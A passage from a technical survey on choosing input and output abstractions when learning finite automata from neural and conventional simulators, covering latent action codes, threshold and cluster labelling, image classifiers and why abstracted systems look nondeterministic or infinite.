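Aichernig and colleagues used the automaton to produce training data for a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. They generated test sequences from the automaton, ran them on the Simulink model and trained the network on the recorded numbers. The network predicts the distance and both speeds from the leader's acceleration and changes of direction. It is a small neural simulator, but no one learned an automaton from it.

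The researchers then checked how well the network predicted which of 86,800 sequences would end in a crash (19.7% did). They compared four ways of generating the training data: random inputs, the tests the learner had run, tests that cover the transitions of the learned automaton, and tests that follow a path in the automaton to *crash*.

| Test strategy | Training sequences | Classification error |
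|---|---|---|
| Random | 200,000 | 7.23% |
| Learner's own tests | 100,000 | 6.36% |
| Learner's own tests | 200,000 | 2.77% |
| Transition coverage | 1,000 | 6.16% |
| Crash-directed | 500 | 5.22% |
| Crash-directed | 5,000 | 2.55% |

Training on 500 crash-directed sequences produced a better network than training on 200,000 random ones, but the comparison favours the crash-directed strategy in two ways. The researchers used the same strategy to generate the evaluation sequences, although they did not reuse any training sequences. The count of 500 also excludes the 260,000 tests used to learn the automaton, so the method saved training data but not simulation time. The result still shows that an incomplete automaton over six symbols can guide tests to rare events, but it doesn't show that the automaton was accurate. Aichernig and colleagues write that accuracy was not their goal, and that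 the hypotheses mainly kept track of what the learner had already tested.

### Cutting ranges with a decision tree

People chose the six symbols in the platoon study, but Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026) derive input ranges from data in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning*. One of their two systems is a commercial program that monitors traffic through a router and reports one of five states, from Safe to Alert. One important input, the number of network flows, has no upper limit.

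Their method, MELA, first runs the system on randomly generated inputs and records what happens. It then trains a decision tree to predict the reported state from the inputs. The tree splits the inputs with tests such as "fewer than 454 flows", and the thresholds in these tests become the borders between symbols. In a simplified example, the three symbols represent fewer than 454 flows, 454 to 3,499, and 3,500 or more. A passive learner then builds the automaton from the relabelled traces.

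Ayoughi and colleagues compared automata built with the decision-tree ranges to automata built with ranges based on human expertise. They tested both on the intrusion detector and an aerospace autopilot benchmark, neither of which is a neural simulator. On average, the automata built with decision trees had 49.20% fewer states and transitions and 41.71% higher accuracy. An engineer can also read and check the symbols, because a symbol such as "between 454 and 3,500 flows" still describes traffic.

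MELA names inputs after the runs are over, so it never has to choose a value within a range. An active learner on a neural simulator would have to choose one, and so decide again between fixed and random values. The tree also needs output labels to predict. The intrusion detector reports one of five states, but a simulator that returns images needs labels before the tree can yield input ranges.

### Latent action codes

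Some neural simulators learn a finite set of actions during training. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained such a simulator on 30,000 hours of video from 2D platform games. The videos did not include the players' button presses, so the model had to infer actions from the images alone.

During training, an encoder network receives the frames up to the present and also the next frame, and outputs a vector x. The model then replaces x with the nearest vector in a codebook e₁, …, e_K:

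z = e_k, where k = argmin_j ‖x − e_j‖.

This step is vector quantization, which *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022) describes in the same form. A decoder network then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and z. Since z is the decoder's only information about the future, training pushes z to encode the most important change between the frames. Bruce and colleagues set K to 8. After training, they kept the codebook and discarded the rest of this action model. A player then chooses a number from 0 to 7 for each frame, at ten frames per second.

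An automata learner could use Genie's eight action codes directly as its input alphabet. Each code stands for exactly one vector, so the mapper doesn't have to choose between vectors, and two different vectors can't share a code. But Genie samples each frame randomly, so its outputs would be repeatable only with a fixed seed. No one appears to have published an automaton learned over such codes.

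The symbols in this alphabet have no known physical meaning. If the sequence 3, 3, 7 leads to a collision in the automaton, a tester can replay it in the simulator but cannot try it on a real vehicle, because no one knows which acceleration 3 stands for. The tester also cannot express a requirement such as "no collision if the leader brakes at less than 1.5 m/s²", or tell whether the eight codes include an emergency stop. An emergency stop may not have received a code, because rare manoeuvres contribute little to the prediction error during training.

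A tester can try to learn what each code means by running it from many starting images and measuring what moves. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning across different inputs in platform games and robot videos. *Olaf-World* (2026) argues that training on isolated clips does not by itself keep a latent action's meaning the same across environments.

#### What else a code contains

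A latent code may also describe changes that the agent did not cause. The encoder sees the next frame, and encoding anything new in that frame can help the decoder. According to *Segment to Focus* (2026), simple linear models of this kind encode whatever varies most between frames, regardless of its source. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) warns that with moving backgrounds, the latent actions can be unrelated to the real ones. Its remedy is to add a small number of real action labels during training.

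Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested this on LAPA, a latent action model for robots. They used pairs of videos in which two different robots made the same movement. They computed a latent action from robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, then had the model use it to continue robot A's video. If the latent action had contained only the movement, the prediction would have shown robot A in its next position, but it looked more like robot B. On a standard measure of image similarity, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than usual at matching A's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse at matching B's.

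Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) are less worried in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*. They joined unrelated videos so that a model could predict the frame after the cut only if the latent action contained the whole frame. The prediction error at least doubled for every type of model, so none of them just copied the next frame into the latent action. The two findings are compatible, because a latent action can be too small to hold an entire new scene and still carry the appearance of a robot arm. That would be a problem for an automaton, since a symbol that should mean "move left" might also change what the simulator shows.

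Garrido and colleagues also compared discrete codes with continuous latent actions on ordinary internet videos. Discrete codes captured complex events less well. When a person walked into the scene, the model with discrete codes produced something closer to a blob. But discrete codes transferred best between videos. The researchers extracted actions from one video, applied them to a second, extracted them again from the second and applied them to the first. On videos of human activity, this round trip increased the prediction error by 3% to 7% for discrete codes and by 13% to 34% for continuous ones. For automata learning, it matters more that symbols have a stable effect than that they can describe complex events, so this comparison favours discrete codes more than the overall results do.

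#### From codes back to named controls

Garrido and colleagues trained a small network, the controller, to translate known commands into latent actions. For robot arms and for navigation, the translated actions produced good predictions, even with discrete codes. The controller needed past frames as well as the command, because latent actions describe movement relative to the camera. The same arm command therefore requires a different latent action when the camera is in a different position. Without past frames, the controller learned to output a latent action that produced no movement. In automata learning, the controller would be part of the mapper, and the mapper's state would include past frames.

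Training the simulator on real actions is simpler where a record of them exists. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) rebuilt Genie in two versions, one with latent codes and one that takes the agent's actual button presses. The second version removes the uncertainty about what a code means. However, an action may still not do what its name suggests. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), which extended that version to 50 games, the button for "up" did almost nothing because the training data rarely contained it. A tester should therefore check the effect of every symbol on a neural simulator, including those with familiar names such as *brake*.

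Google DeepMind's later simulators also use named controls. People play Genie 2 with a keyboard and mouse, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Genie 3 added text commands that change the weather or introduce new characters, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "promptable world events". According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, Genie 4 users can type a new prompt at any point while they move through the world. Keys suit an automata learner well because they produce a limited number of symbols. For example, four keys, each pressed or not, make 16. Text has no such limit, so a tester would have to choose a few fixed sentences and treat each as a symbol.

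Much of the later research on latent actions has moved away from small codebooks. Garrido and colleagues used vectors of 128 numbers by default, and a grid with just two levels per number would have 2¹²⁸ symbols. *CLAW* (2026) also uses continuous vectors, restricted to the surface of a sphere. *OneLA* (2026) learns a continuous set of latent actions shared by driving, robotics, games and navigation, and maps each domain's native controls onto it. When a simulator includes such a mapping, an engineer would do better to choose symbols from the native controls, which have fewer dimensions and known units, and leave the latent vectors inside the system under learning.

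## Choosing output labels for continuous observations

The output abstraction is the part of the mapper that assigns labels to observations. It determines which situations the learner can tell apart and what a model checker can test afterwards. If a gap of 1 metre and a gap of 9 metres share a label, no property of the automaton can distinguish them.

A designer can take the boundaries between labels from the safety property, space them evenly, fit them to recorded data, or set them with a neural network.

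### Thresholds from the safety property

Engineers often write requirements for physical systems in signal temporal logic (STL). Its smallest parts are comparisons between a signal and a constant, such as d < 10, where d is the distance to the car in front. Logical operators combine these comparisons, and temporal operators add timing. The operator □ means "at every step", and ◇[i,j) means "at some step from i up to but not including j, counted from now". A requirement for the driving simulator might be:

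□(d ≥ 2) ∧ □(d < 10 ⇒ ◇[0,4)(d ≥ 10)).

In words, the gap never falls below 2 metres, and whenever it is below 10 metres, it is back to at least 10 within three steps. The formula has two thresholds, so the mapper needs two output bits. Let p stand for d < 2 and q for d < 10. A run could then look like this:

| Step | Distance (m) | p | q | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | *far* |
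| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | *far* |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0 | 1 | *close* |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0 | 1 | *close* |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 | *far* |

Two bits could make four labels, but any distance below 2 is also below 10, so only three are possible. The third is *too close*, for p = q = 1. Replacing the comparisons with the bits turns the requirement into □¬p ∧ □(q ⇒ ◇[0,4)¬q), which a model checker can test on the automaton. The mapper needs no memory, because the model checker handles the timing. However, one step in the formula must equal one step of the automaton. If each input symbol lasts two simulator steps, "within three steps" allows six simulator steps instead of three.

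For his tool FalCAuN, Waga built an output alphabet for each group of similar requirements, using the coarsest division of the outputs that still determines whether each inequality in the group holds. His transmission model outputs the car's speed, the engine's rotation and the gear. One group contains nine speed limits, from 100 to 120 in steps of 2.5, which give ten labels. Another contains eight requirements but only four different speed thresholds, so it needs five labels. Waga grouped the requirements because engineers may not know the exact limit in advance. An automaton with the ten labels can be used to check all nine limits, whereas one with only the labels "below 120" and "at least 120" can be used to check only the limit of 120.

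With mᵢ thresholds on signal i, there can be up to (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)… labels, so nine thresholds on each of three signals give up to 1,000 labels. The bound on the number of queries for L# depends on the number of inputs and states but not on the number of outputs, so extra output labels don't raise it directly, as extra inputs do. But a finer set of labels can separate states that a coarser set would merge, and learning the additional states takes more queries.

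#### Keeping only what the requirement needs

Even the coarsest division that respects every inequality may be finer than necessary. In *Efficient Black-Box Checking with Specification-Guided Abstraction*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and colleagues merge outputs whenever this cannot change whether the system satisfies the requirement. One of their requirements for a transmission simulator is that at every step, either the speed is below 105 and the gear below 3, or the rotation is below 4,650. These three comparisons can produce eight labels, but two are enough because the requirement depends only on whether the whole condition holds. Matsumoto and colleagues prove that the reduced machine satisfies the requirement exactly when the original does, and the reduced machine can have fewer states.

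In the experiments, the reduction made checking faster for some requirements and slower for others. With fewer labels, the learner has less evidence for telling states apart and may need longer sequences, which could explain the slower cases. The labels also fit only one requirement, so a new requirement may mean learning again. The current version of FalCAuN includes an output mapper based on this idea.

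#### What thresholds miss

A threshold on the distance cannot express a trend such as *shrinking*. That needs a mapper with memory, as in the original driving example. The designer has to compute a new signal, such as the current distance minus the previous one, and threshold it at zero. FalCAuN lets users define such signals.

Thresholds also hide how close a run came to a violation. In the example, 2.1 metres and 9.9 metres both get the label *close*, so the automaton cannot show that one of them is nearly a violation. A test program can still read the raw numbers. FalCAuN does this when it searches for new tests, favouring runs that come closer to breaking the requirement.

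### Uniform grids

A designer can use a grid without having a finished property. For each signal, the designer chooses a lower limit, an upper limit and a number of equal-width cells. A value's label is the number of its cell, and values beyond the limits go into the outermost cells.

In the older command-line interface described in FalCAuN's *Obsolete CLI interface*, users specify the cells in a text file. Each row lists the upper bounds of the cells for one signal, and the last bound must be infinity so that every value has a cell. The documentation's example has the rows "10, 40, inf", "0, 50, 100, inf" and "inf", which make 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 combinations. The third signal has only one cell, so it has no effect on the label. The format also allows unequal cells, including ones taken from a safety property.

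Grids of observations grow with the number of dimensions, just as grids of actions do. Lunar Lander, a common test environment in which an agent lands a spacecraft, returns eight numbers at each step, so dividing each number's range into ten cells gives 100 million labels. A grid over pixels is infeasible, because even a 64 by 64 black-and-white image with one bit per pixel has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible labels.

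Grid borders may also fall in the wrong places. With cells 5 metres wide, a gap of 1 metre and a gap of 4 metres get the same label, so the automaton cannot show whether the gap ever falls below 2 metres. Cells 2 metres wide would fix this, but covering distances up to 100 metres would then take 50 labels, when three are enough for the requirement above. Keeping the wide cells and adding a border at 2 metres uses fewer labels.

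A designer can keep a grid small by leaving out signals that do little to predict the hazard. Ayoughi and colleagues choose input signals this way, using information gain, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For their intrusion detector, they kept the number of network flows and the number of unanswered flows because these best predicted its state. They also kept the type of user, which the requirements refer to, and dropped the port, the protocol and the packet size. The same calculation could rank a simulator's observations by how well they predict a hazard. But it scores each variable separately, so it can miss two variables that are informative only in combination, such as the positions of two cars on the same road.

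### Clusters fitted to data

A run may never reach most of a grid's cells. Clustering avoids unused labels by placing them only where there are observations. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) use clustering in CASTLE, a method that learns a finite model of an environment from recordings of an agent acting in it. They tested CASTLE with pretrained neural-network agents on four control tasks from OpenAI Gym, whose environments are conventional simulators rather than neural ones.

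#### From a recording to labels

For each task, Tappler and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes. They then labelled every observation in four steps:

1. They reduced the number of dimensions where there were many. The automatic version uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate observations in which the agent chose different actions. In the other version, a person proposes a few features and trains small decision trees to predict the agent's action from them. If the trees predict about as well from these features as from the full observation, the features are good enough.
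2. They rescaled each remaining dimension to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Without this step, a quantity with large numerical values would dominate the distances in the next step.
3. They grouped the observations with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each observation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its observations, and repeats. Afterwards, the label of a reduced observation x is the number j of the centre cⱼ that minimizes ‖x − cⱼ‖.
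4. They added labels for special situations. The first observation in an episode gets the label *init* instead of a cluster number, so all starting positions look the same to the learner. An observation that completes the task gets *goal* in addition to its cluster number, and one that ends the episode in failure gets *bad*.

The label *bad* can depend on time as well as on the observation. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb a steep hill within 200 steps or the episode fails. The same position and speed can therefore get the label *bad* at step 200 but only a cluster number at step 50.

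The probabilistic learner IOALERGIA then built a model from the labelled episodes. From this model, CASTLE computed the policy most likely to reach the goal. It ran the policy on the simulator for 50 new episodes, added them to the data and learned the model again. Tappler and colleagues repeated this 25 times for most tasks and 15 times for Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two links has to swing up to a given height. The table gives averages over five experiments.

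| Task | Dimensions | Reduction | Clusters | States in model | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | By hand | 256 | 472 | 42% |
| Acrobot | 6 | LDA | 256 | 482 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | By hand | 512 | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | LDA | 512 | 1,100 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | 2 | None | 256 | 363 | 42% |
| Cartpole | 4 | None | 128 | 213 | 88% |

The Acrobot figures are for a limit of 100 steps, and they rise to 82% and 35% with 130 steps. The 42% for Mountain Car may refer to a stricter target, because Tappler and colleagues write that their policies easily complete that task.

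The models are small compared with the recordings, which contain between 210,000 and 560,000 observations per task. No observation occurs twice, so without clusters each would have become a separate state. The models have 1.4 to 2.2 times as many states as clusters because the learner splits a cluster when observations in it lead to different futures.

#### Hand-made and automatic reduction

For both Acrobot and Lunar Lander, features chosen by hand worked far better than LDA. The two methods produced models of almost the same size, so a model's number of states doesn't show whether its labels have lost important information. LDA may have done worse partly because it can keep at most one dimension fewer than the number of actions. Lunar Lander has four actions, so LDA reduces its eight dimensions to at most three.

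Tappler and colleagues report that the policies from both Lunar Lander models avoided crashing the spacecraft, and that the failures came from hovering near the landing site, so the lower success rate does not reflect more crashes. With hand-made features, the policy earned a higher average reward than two of the three neural agents used for comparison. This shows that the labels contain enough information to complete the task, but it is weaker evidence that the model is adequate for a safety analysis, because a policy can succeed by staying in the part of the environment that the model describes well.

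Both kinds of reduction also depend on the agent, because they keep what helps to predict its actions. If a badly trained driving agent ignores pedestrians, the distance to the nearest pedestrian does not help to predict whether the agent brakes, and the reduction may discard it. An engineer would then have to add this distance back by hand so that the labels include the danger the agent ignores.

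#### The number of clusters

To set the number of clusters, Tappler and colleagues started with the elbow method, which looks for the point beyond which extra clusters no longer bring observations much closer to their centres. Larger numbers worked better in further experiments. In Mountain Car, models with 256 clusters led to better policies than those with 128 or 64, and in Cartpole, 128 clusters did better than two smaller numbers. More clusters help the learner distinguish situations, but learning takes longer. They eventually chose the number according to how complex each environment seemed, judged by its number of dimensions.

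#### Where clusters fail

K-means gives each observation the label of the nearest centre, however far away that centre is. Suppose the recorded gaps in the driving simulator never fell below 15 metres, and the lowest centre is at 16 metres. A gap of 1 metre then gets the same label as a gap of 16 metres. This is a serious problem for safety testing, because competent agents rarely produce dangerous observations. A mapper could output *unknown* whenever the distance to the nearest centre exceeds a limit, or the designer could add deliberately bad runs to the recordings.

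Ayoughi and colleagues object to clustering more generally because it groups values by numerical similarity instead of by how the system behaves. A cluster can contain values on both sides of a hazard's boundary, and its label would not show this. Tappler and colleagues allow extra labels based on expert knowledge, such as labels for potentially dangerous situations. In the driving example, a designer could combine a cluster number with the bit for "below 2 metres". The clusters would then separate situations with different futures, and the bit would preserve the safety condition.

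Small differences also matter near the border between two clusters. When CASTLE runs a policy, it therefore keeps up to four model states as candidates and gives more weight to those whose cluster centre is close to the current observation. A learner for Mealy machines, by contrast, treats two observations on opposite sides of a border as different outputs, however close they are.

### Discrete codes from neural networks

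For images, distances between raw observations mean little, because moving the camera slightly can change every pixel. A neural network can instead learn features or codes that are easier to group.

#### Quantized policies and world models

In an early example, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019), Koul, Greydanus and Fern started with neural policies that had a continuous memory. They trained two small networks, called quantized bottlenecks, one to compress the features of each observation and the other to compress the memory. Each network produced a short code whose elements could be only −1, 0 or 1. They then put both networks into the policy, trained it further and recorded which codes followed which. For the video game Pong, a perfect policy needed only three memory states and ten observation codes.

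This produced a finite model of a neural controller, but the observation codes could also serve as output labels for a simulator of the same game. The main parameter is the length of the code. With eight elements there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codes, although a run may use only a few. Training keeps the details the policy needs to choose its actions and may discard others, so two frames with the same code can differ in ways that matter for safety, just as two observations with the same CASTLE label can.

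Some neural simulators already use discrete codes internally. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which represents each moment partly by 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. During a simulated run, the network predicts these values before it produces an image, so a mapper could read a label without processing a frame. The variables have 32³² possible combinations, about 10⁴⁸, so a designer would have to cluster the combinations or use only a few variables. Two variables give 1,024 labels, and three give 32,768.

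Nobody assigns a meaning to these variables, and training the same network again may give a different set of codes. Training rewards codes that help reconstruct the image, so a change of background may affect many variables while a small object near the car's bumper affects none of those the designer selected. DreamerV2 also draws the values at random from predicted probabilities. A mapper could always take the most probable value, but the simulator would have to do the same internally, or the random values would still affect what happens next. Part of the simulator's memory is continuous, so two moments with identical codes can have different futures.

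#### Symbols from robot observations

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo et al., 2026) uses learned symbols to build robot controllers. Its method, ENAP, turns recordings of successful robot runs into an automaton that guides a neural controller. The automaton describes the controller, so its inputs are observation symbols and its outputs are actions. An automaton describing a simulator would instead take actions as inputs and produce observation symbols as outputs, but the step from camera image to symbol would be the same.

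A neural network called the encoder converts the camera images and the robot's position readings into lists of numbers. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions, groups these lists, and each group becomes a symbol. Unlike k-means, it determines the number of groups from the data. It leaves isolated lists ungrouped, so a mapper would need a rule for labelling them. In one analysis, Pan and colleagues assigned them to the nearest group.

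ENAP can reuse the encoder of an existing policy. If there is none, it builds one on DINOv2, a general image network, and alternates between two stages. It first groups the observations and learns an automaton. It then keeps the automaton fixed and trains the encoder and the controller to reproduce the recorded actions, with a penalty that pulls each observation toward the centre of its group. The next round regroups the observations with the improved encoder, so the alphabet changes during training.

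To decide which automaton state a run is in, ENAP uses a recurrent network that summarizes the past symbols and actions in 64 numbers. Two histories belong to the same state if the cosine similarity of their summaries exceeds a threshold. ENAP then runs a modified L* that works only from recordings, about 400 per task in simulation and 25 per task on a real robot. To answer an output query, it searches the recordings for similar histories and looks up what happened next. In place of an equivalence query, it checks whether the automaton has a path that matches the symbols and approximate actions of each test recording. ENAP can't answer an output query if the symbol never followed the given history in the recordings, so in practice it is a passive learner.

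Pan and colleagues tested ENAP in two conventional simulators, ManiSkill and CALVIN, and on a real robot arm. The table compares its success rates with those of the best neural policy they tested without an automaton. The table omits one simulated task and the reference policies, which had privileged training.

| Task | Setting | ENAP | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | ManiSkill | 76.0% | 73.6% |
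| Insert a peg | ManiSkill | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Five steps in a fixed order | CALVIN | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Five steps that depend on subgoals | CALVIN | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Stack Lego bricks | Real robot | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Sort cans by colour | Real robot | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Move a clothes hanger | Real robot | 94.1% | 64.7% |

The percentages for the real robot are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests only 17 trials per task. The CALVIN version used the encoder from a policy called FLOWER and outperformed FLOWER with 571 million parameters instead of 947 million.

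The automaton supplies only an average action for each transition, and another network corrects it using the encoder's full output. This network can compensate when a symbol merges two situations that require slightly different movements, so these results do not show that the symbols alone contain enough information. A model checker has only the symbols and cannot make this correction.

In the Lego task, Pan and colleagues placed a brick in six starting positions, which ENAP grouped into three branches. It combined positions that looked alike, such as those along the camera's line of sight. This grouping keeps a controller's automaton small, but it could be a serious loss when checking a property such as "the gripper never reaches more than 20 centimetres from its base", because positions along the line of sight differ mainly in their distance from the camera.

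The symbols also depend on design choices. For the peg task, three encoders led to different automata. An intermediate similarity threshold gave the best success rates. When Pan and colleagues left out the part of the training that separates histories at changes of symbol, the automaton broke into fragments with ambiguous transitions. They also used GPT to name the states from representative examples, with names such as "Hold". These names can make a diagram easier to read, but a tester should check which observations "Hold" covers before writing a safety property about it.

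### Labels from image classifiers

The small network trained on platoon data predicts a distance and two speeds, so an engineer can apply thresholds to its outputs directly. A video simulator returns only an image, from which the mapper must determine whether the gripper touches the hot plate. Because a person cannot inspect the frames of 100,000 queries, the mapper needs an image classifier, a network trained to assign labels such as *contact* and *no contact*. Alternatively, a network can estimate the distance between the gripper and the plate, and the mapper can apply a threshold to the estimate, but errors in the estimate will still give some frames the wrong label.

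The learned automaton then describes the simulator and the classifier together. If *contact* never appears in it, a model checker can prove at most that the classifier never outputs *contact*, but the gripper may still touch the plate in some frames.

Even a small error rate affects many runs. If a classifier has an independent 1% chance of mislabelling each frame, the chance of at least one wrong label in a run of 50 frames is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Trap outputs like those in the platoon study make false alarms worse, because one frame wrongly labelled *crash* changes all later labels until the next reset.

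When a hazard is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows contact, and the classifier detects 99% of these but also labels 1% of the other frames *contact*. In 100,000 frames, it will detect 99 of the 100 contact frames and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its *contact* labels are correct. A tester can find the false alarms by inspecting the flagged frames, but this won't reveal the missed contact.

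With a fixed random seed, an ordinary classifier makes the same errors every time the learner repeats a run. The repeated runs do not contradict each other, so the learner builds the errors into the automaton as if they were the simulator's behaviour. If the seed changes between runs, small differences in the pixels can change the label, and the same input sequence may produce different outputs.

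A classifier's accuracy on real photographs is also a poor guide to its accuracy on generated frames. A neural simulator is likely to produce blurred or distorted images in situations that were rare in its training data, which usually include collisions. The engineer should therefore measure the classifier's errors on frames from the simulator itself, and count missed hazards separately from false alarms. This takes a lot of manual work, because even if a person checks 300 randomly chosen contact frames and finds that the classifier missed none, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of such frames.

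Most classifiers return a score before they choose a label, and the engineer can use that score to reduce missed hazards. For example, the mapper could output *no contact* for scores below 0.1, *contact* for scores above 0.9 and *unclear* in between. A model checker can then treat *unclear* as contact, which turns some misses into false alarms that a person can review. This doesn't help with frames where the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.

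## Why the abstracted system can look nondeterministic or infinite

Even with a well-chosen alphabet, the learner may get two different answers to the same query, or keep finding new states until it runs out of time. Testers can easily confuse three different problems:

- A conflict: two runs have the same abstract inputs but different abstract outputs, so no Mealy machine fits both.
- An ambiguous label: the same label and the same input lead to several next labels. This only causes trouble if someone treats the current label as the whole state.
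- Endless states: there are no conflicts, but no finite automaton gives the right outputs for every input sequence.

A system with a single number x as its state can have all three. After a reset, x is 0. Each step halves x and adds the input u:

x′ = x/2 + u.

The mapper outputs *high* if x′ exceeds a threshold θ and *low* otherwise.

### Three causes of conflicts

Suppose θ = 1 and the learner sends the symbol *up* right after a reset. Each of the following faults can make the output *low* in one run and *high* in another.

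1. The symbol has several concretizations. If the mapper picks any u from 0.97 to 1.07, then x′ also lies between 0.97 and 1.07. The two strengths of *brake* in the driving example caused a conflict of this kind.
2. The simulator is random. If *up* is always 1.02 but each step adds noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, x′ again lies between 0.97 and 1.07.
3. The reset is imperfect. If *up* is always 1.02 and there is no noise, but the reset leaves x anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the range of x′ is the same once more.

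The labels alone are not enough to identify which fault is present. In a neural simulator, a reset is imperfect if frames from the previous run stay in the window. If the system under learning includes a controller, the reset must also clear the controller's memory.

Conflicts that occur only early in a run suggest a bad reset rather than noise. The example system halves a reset error at every step, so an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.003 after five steps, whereas new noise enters at every step. This does not hold for systems that amplify small differences, where a tiny reset error may not change a label until late in the run.

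### Deriving the states from the threshold

Now suppose there are only two input symbols, +1 and −1, each with exactly that value, there is no noise, and every reset is exact. Conflicts are then impossible, but the number of states still depends on the threshold.

Two values of x need separate states if some sequence of further inputs gives them different labels. To find these values, one can pull the threshold back through the dynamics. For any number c,

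x/2 + u > c exactly when x > 2c − 2u.

Which side of c the next value falls on therefore depends on which side of 2c − 2u the current value falls on, so 2c − 2u becomes a new cut. Since x always stays strictly between −2 and 2, only cuts inside that range matter. Each new cut must be pulled back in the same way until no new ones appear.

With θ = 0, the cuts are at −2 for input +1 and at 2 for input −1. Neither divides the state range, so one state is enough, and the output is the sign of the input. With θ = 1, input +1 gives a cut at 0 and input −1 gives one at 4, which is out of range. Pulling back the cut at 0 gives −2 and 2 again, so only the cut at 0 remains, and there are two states.

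With θ = 4/3, input +1 gives a cut at 2/3. Pulling this back gives −2/3 for input +1, and pulling back −2/3 gives 2/3 for input −1. All other cuts are out of range. The two cuts divide the values of x into three states:

| State | Values of x | After +1 | After −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below −2/3 | B, *low* | A, *low* |
| B (initial) | −2/3 to 2/3 | C, *low* | A, *low* |
| C | above 2/3 | C, *high* | B, *low* |

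No run lands exactly on a cut, because every value the system can reach is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

### One label with several successors

The three-state machine is deterministic, but its labels are ambiguous. After a reset, input +1 leads to x = 1 and input −1 leads to x = −1, and the output is *low* in both cases. If the next input is +1, the first run reaches 1.5 and the output is *high*, while the second reaches 0.5 and the output is *low*. So *low* has two possible successors under +1.

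A learner handles this correctly because it distinguishes states by their future behavior, and so separates C from A. The problem arises when an engineer builds a transition table from logged triples of label, input and next label. That table allows +1 to lead from *low* to *low* forever, although in the real system three +1 inputs in a row always end in *high*, whatever happened before. A model checker using this table would report violations that cannot occur.

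Control engineers have studied such tables for decades in work on quantized systems, whose state they can measure only by the interval it falls in. Lunze (1992), in *Qualitative modelling of continuous-variable systems by means of nondeterministic automata*, considers linear systems x′ = Ax + Bu, where each input symbol has one fixed value. His automaton has a state for each region of the grid and a transition to every region that the system can reach from some point of the current one. The automaton can produce every label sequence of the real system, but it can usually produce others too, which Lunze calls spurious solutions. They arise because the automaton keeps only the current region, while the next region also depends on where the system is within that region. Lunze was still able to use such an automaton to design a controller that balances an inverted pendulum.

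Lunze also worked out when the ambiguity disappears for systems without input and with equally wide intervals. In one dimension, the factor multiplying x must be 1 divided by an odd whole number. If the intervals have width 1 and are centred on the whole numbers, dividing by three sends the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 into the one around 0, but halving sends it to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which straddles the border at 0.5. Lunze's slides *Discrete-event Modelling and Diagnosis of Quantised Systems* treat this condition as an exception and date it to 1994. Almost any other system has ambiguous labels, so ambiguity doesn't show that the labels are badly chosen.

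However, ambiguity about the starting state can make repeated runs conflict. Lunze notes that an input sequence produces only one label sequence from an exact starting state, but can produce several if only the state's region is known. For example, if a tester returns a robot to "about 30 metres" before each run, the reset restores the label but not necessarily the exact state, so the same inputs can produce different labels.

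### No conflict and no finite automaton

For thresholds such as √2, there are infinitely many cuts. Each cut c other than 0 has exactly one successor inside the range, which is 2c − 2 if c is positive and 2c + 2 if it is negative. Starting from √2, the first five successors are about 0.828, −0.343, 1.314, 0.627 and −0.745. No cut repeats, because each is a different power of two times √2, plus a whole number, and if two were equal, √2 would be rational. Every cut also separates values that the system can reach. After n steps the reachable values are evenly spaced, 2²⁻ⁿ apart, so some run eventually lands between any two cuts. The system therefore needs infinitely many states, even though it has only two inputs and two outputs and always gives the same outputs for the same input sequence.

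If θ is a fraction, the denominators of the cuts never grow, and only finitely many such fractions lie between −2 and 2. The automaton is then finite, but it can be much larger than the threshold would suggest:

| Threshold | States |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 4/3 | 3 |
| 1.3 | 7 |
| 1.33 | 24 |
| 1.333 | 105 |
| √2 | infinitely many |

Rabin's *Probabilistic Automata* (1963) analysed the same system in terms of p, the probability that a machine moving at random between two states ends in the accepting one. Setting x = 4p − 2 gives the halving rule above, except that Rabin's runs start at x = −2. Rabin stated that every rational threshold gives a finite automaton. He also proved that some thresholds do not, because different thresholds give different sets of accepted input sequences, and there are uncountably many thresholds but only countably many finite automata.

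A computer stores √2 as a fraction, so the stored threshold has a last cut. With 64-bit numbers and otherwise exact arithmetic, the automaton would have 54 states. These states would still be hard to find, because only one particular sequence of k inputs reveals the k-th cut. A random sequence of 20 inputs has about a one in a million chance of being that sequence. A learner with a limited number of tests will therefore usually stop at a small automaton that passes them all but is wrong on some longer sequences. A large hypothesis doesn't show whether the true automaton is finite either, and the 6,011 states from the platoon study could belong to a finite automaton or an infinite one.

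### When recent inputs determine the label

Two conditions together guarantee a finite automaton:

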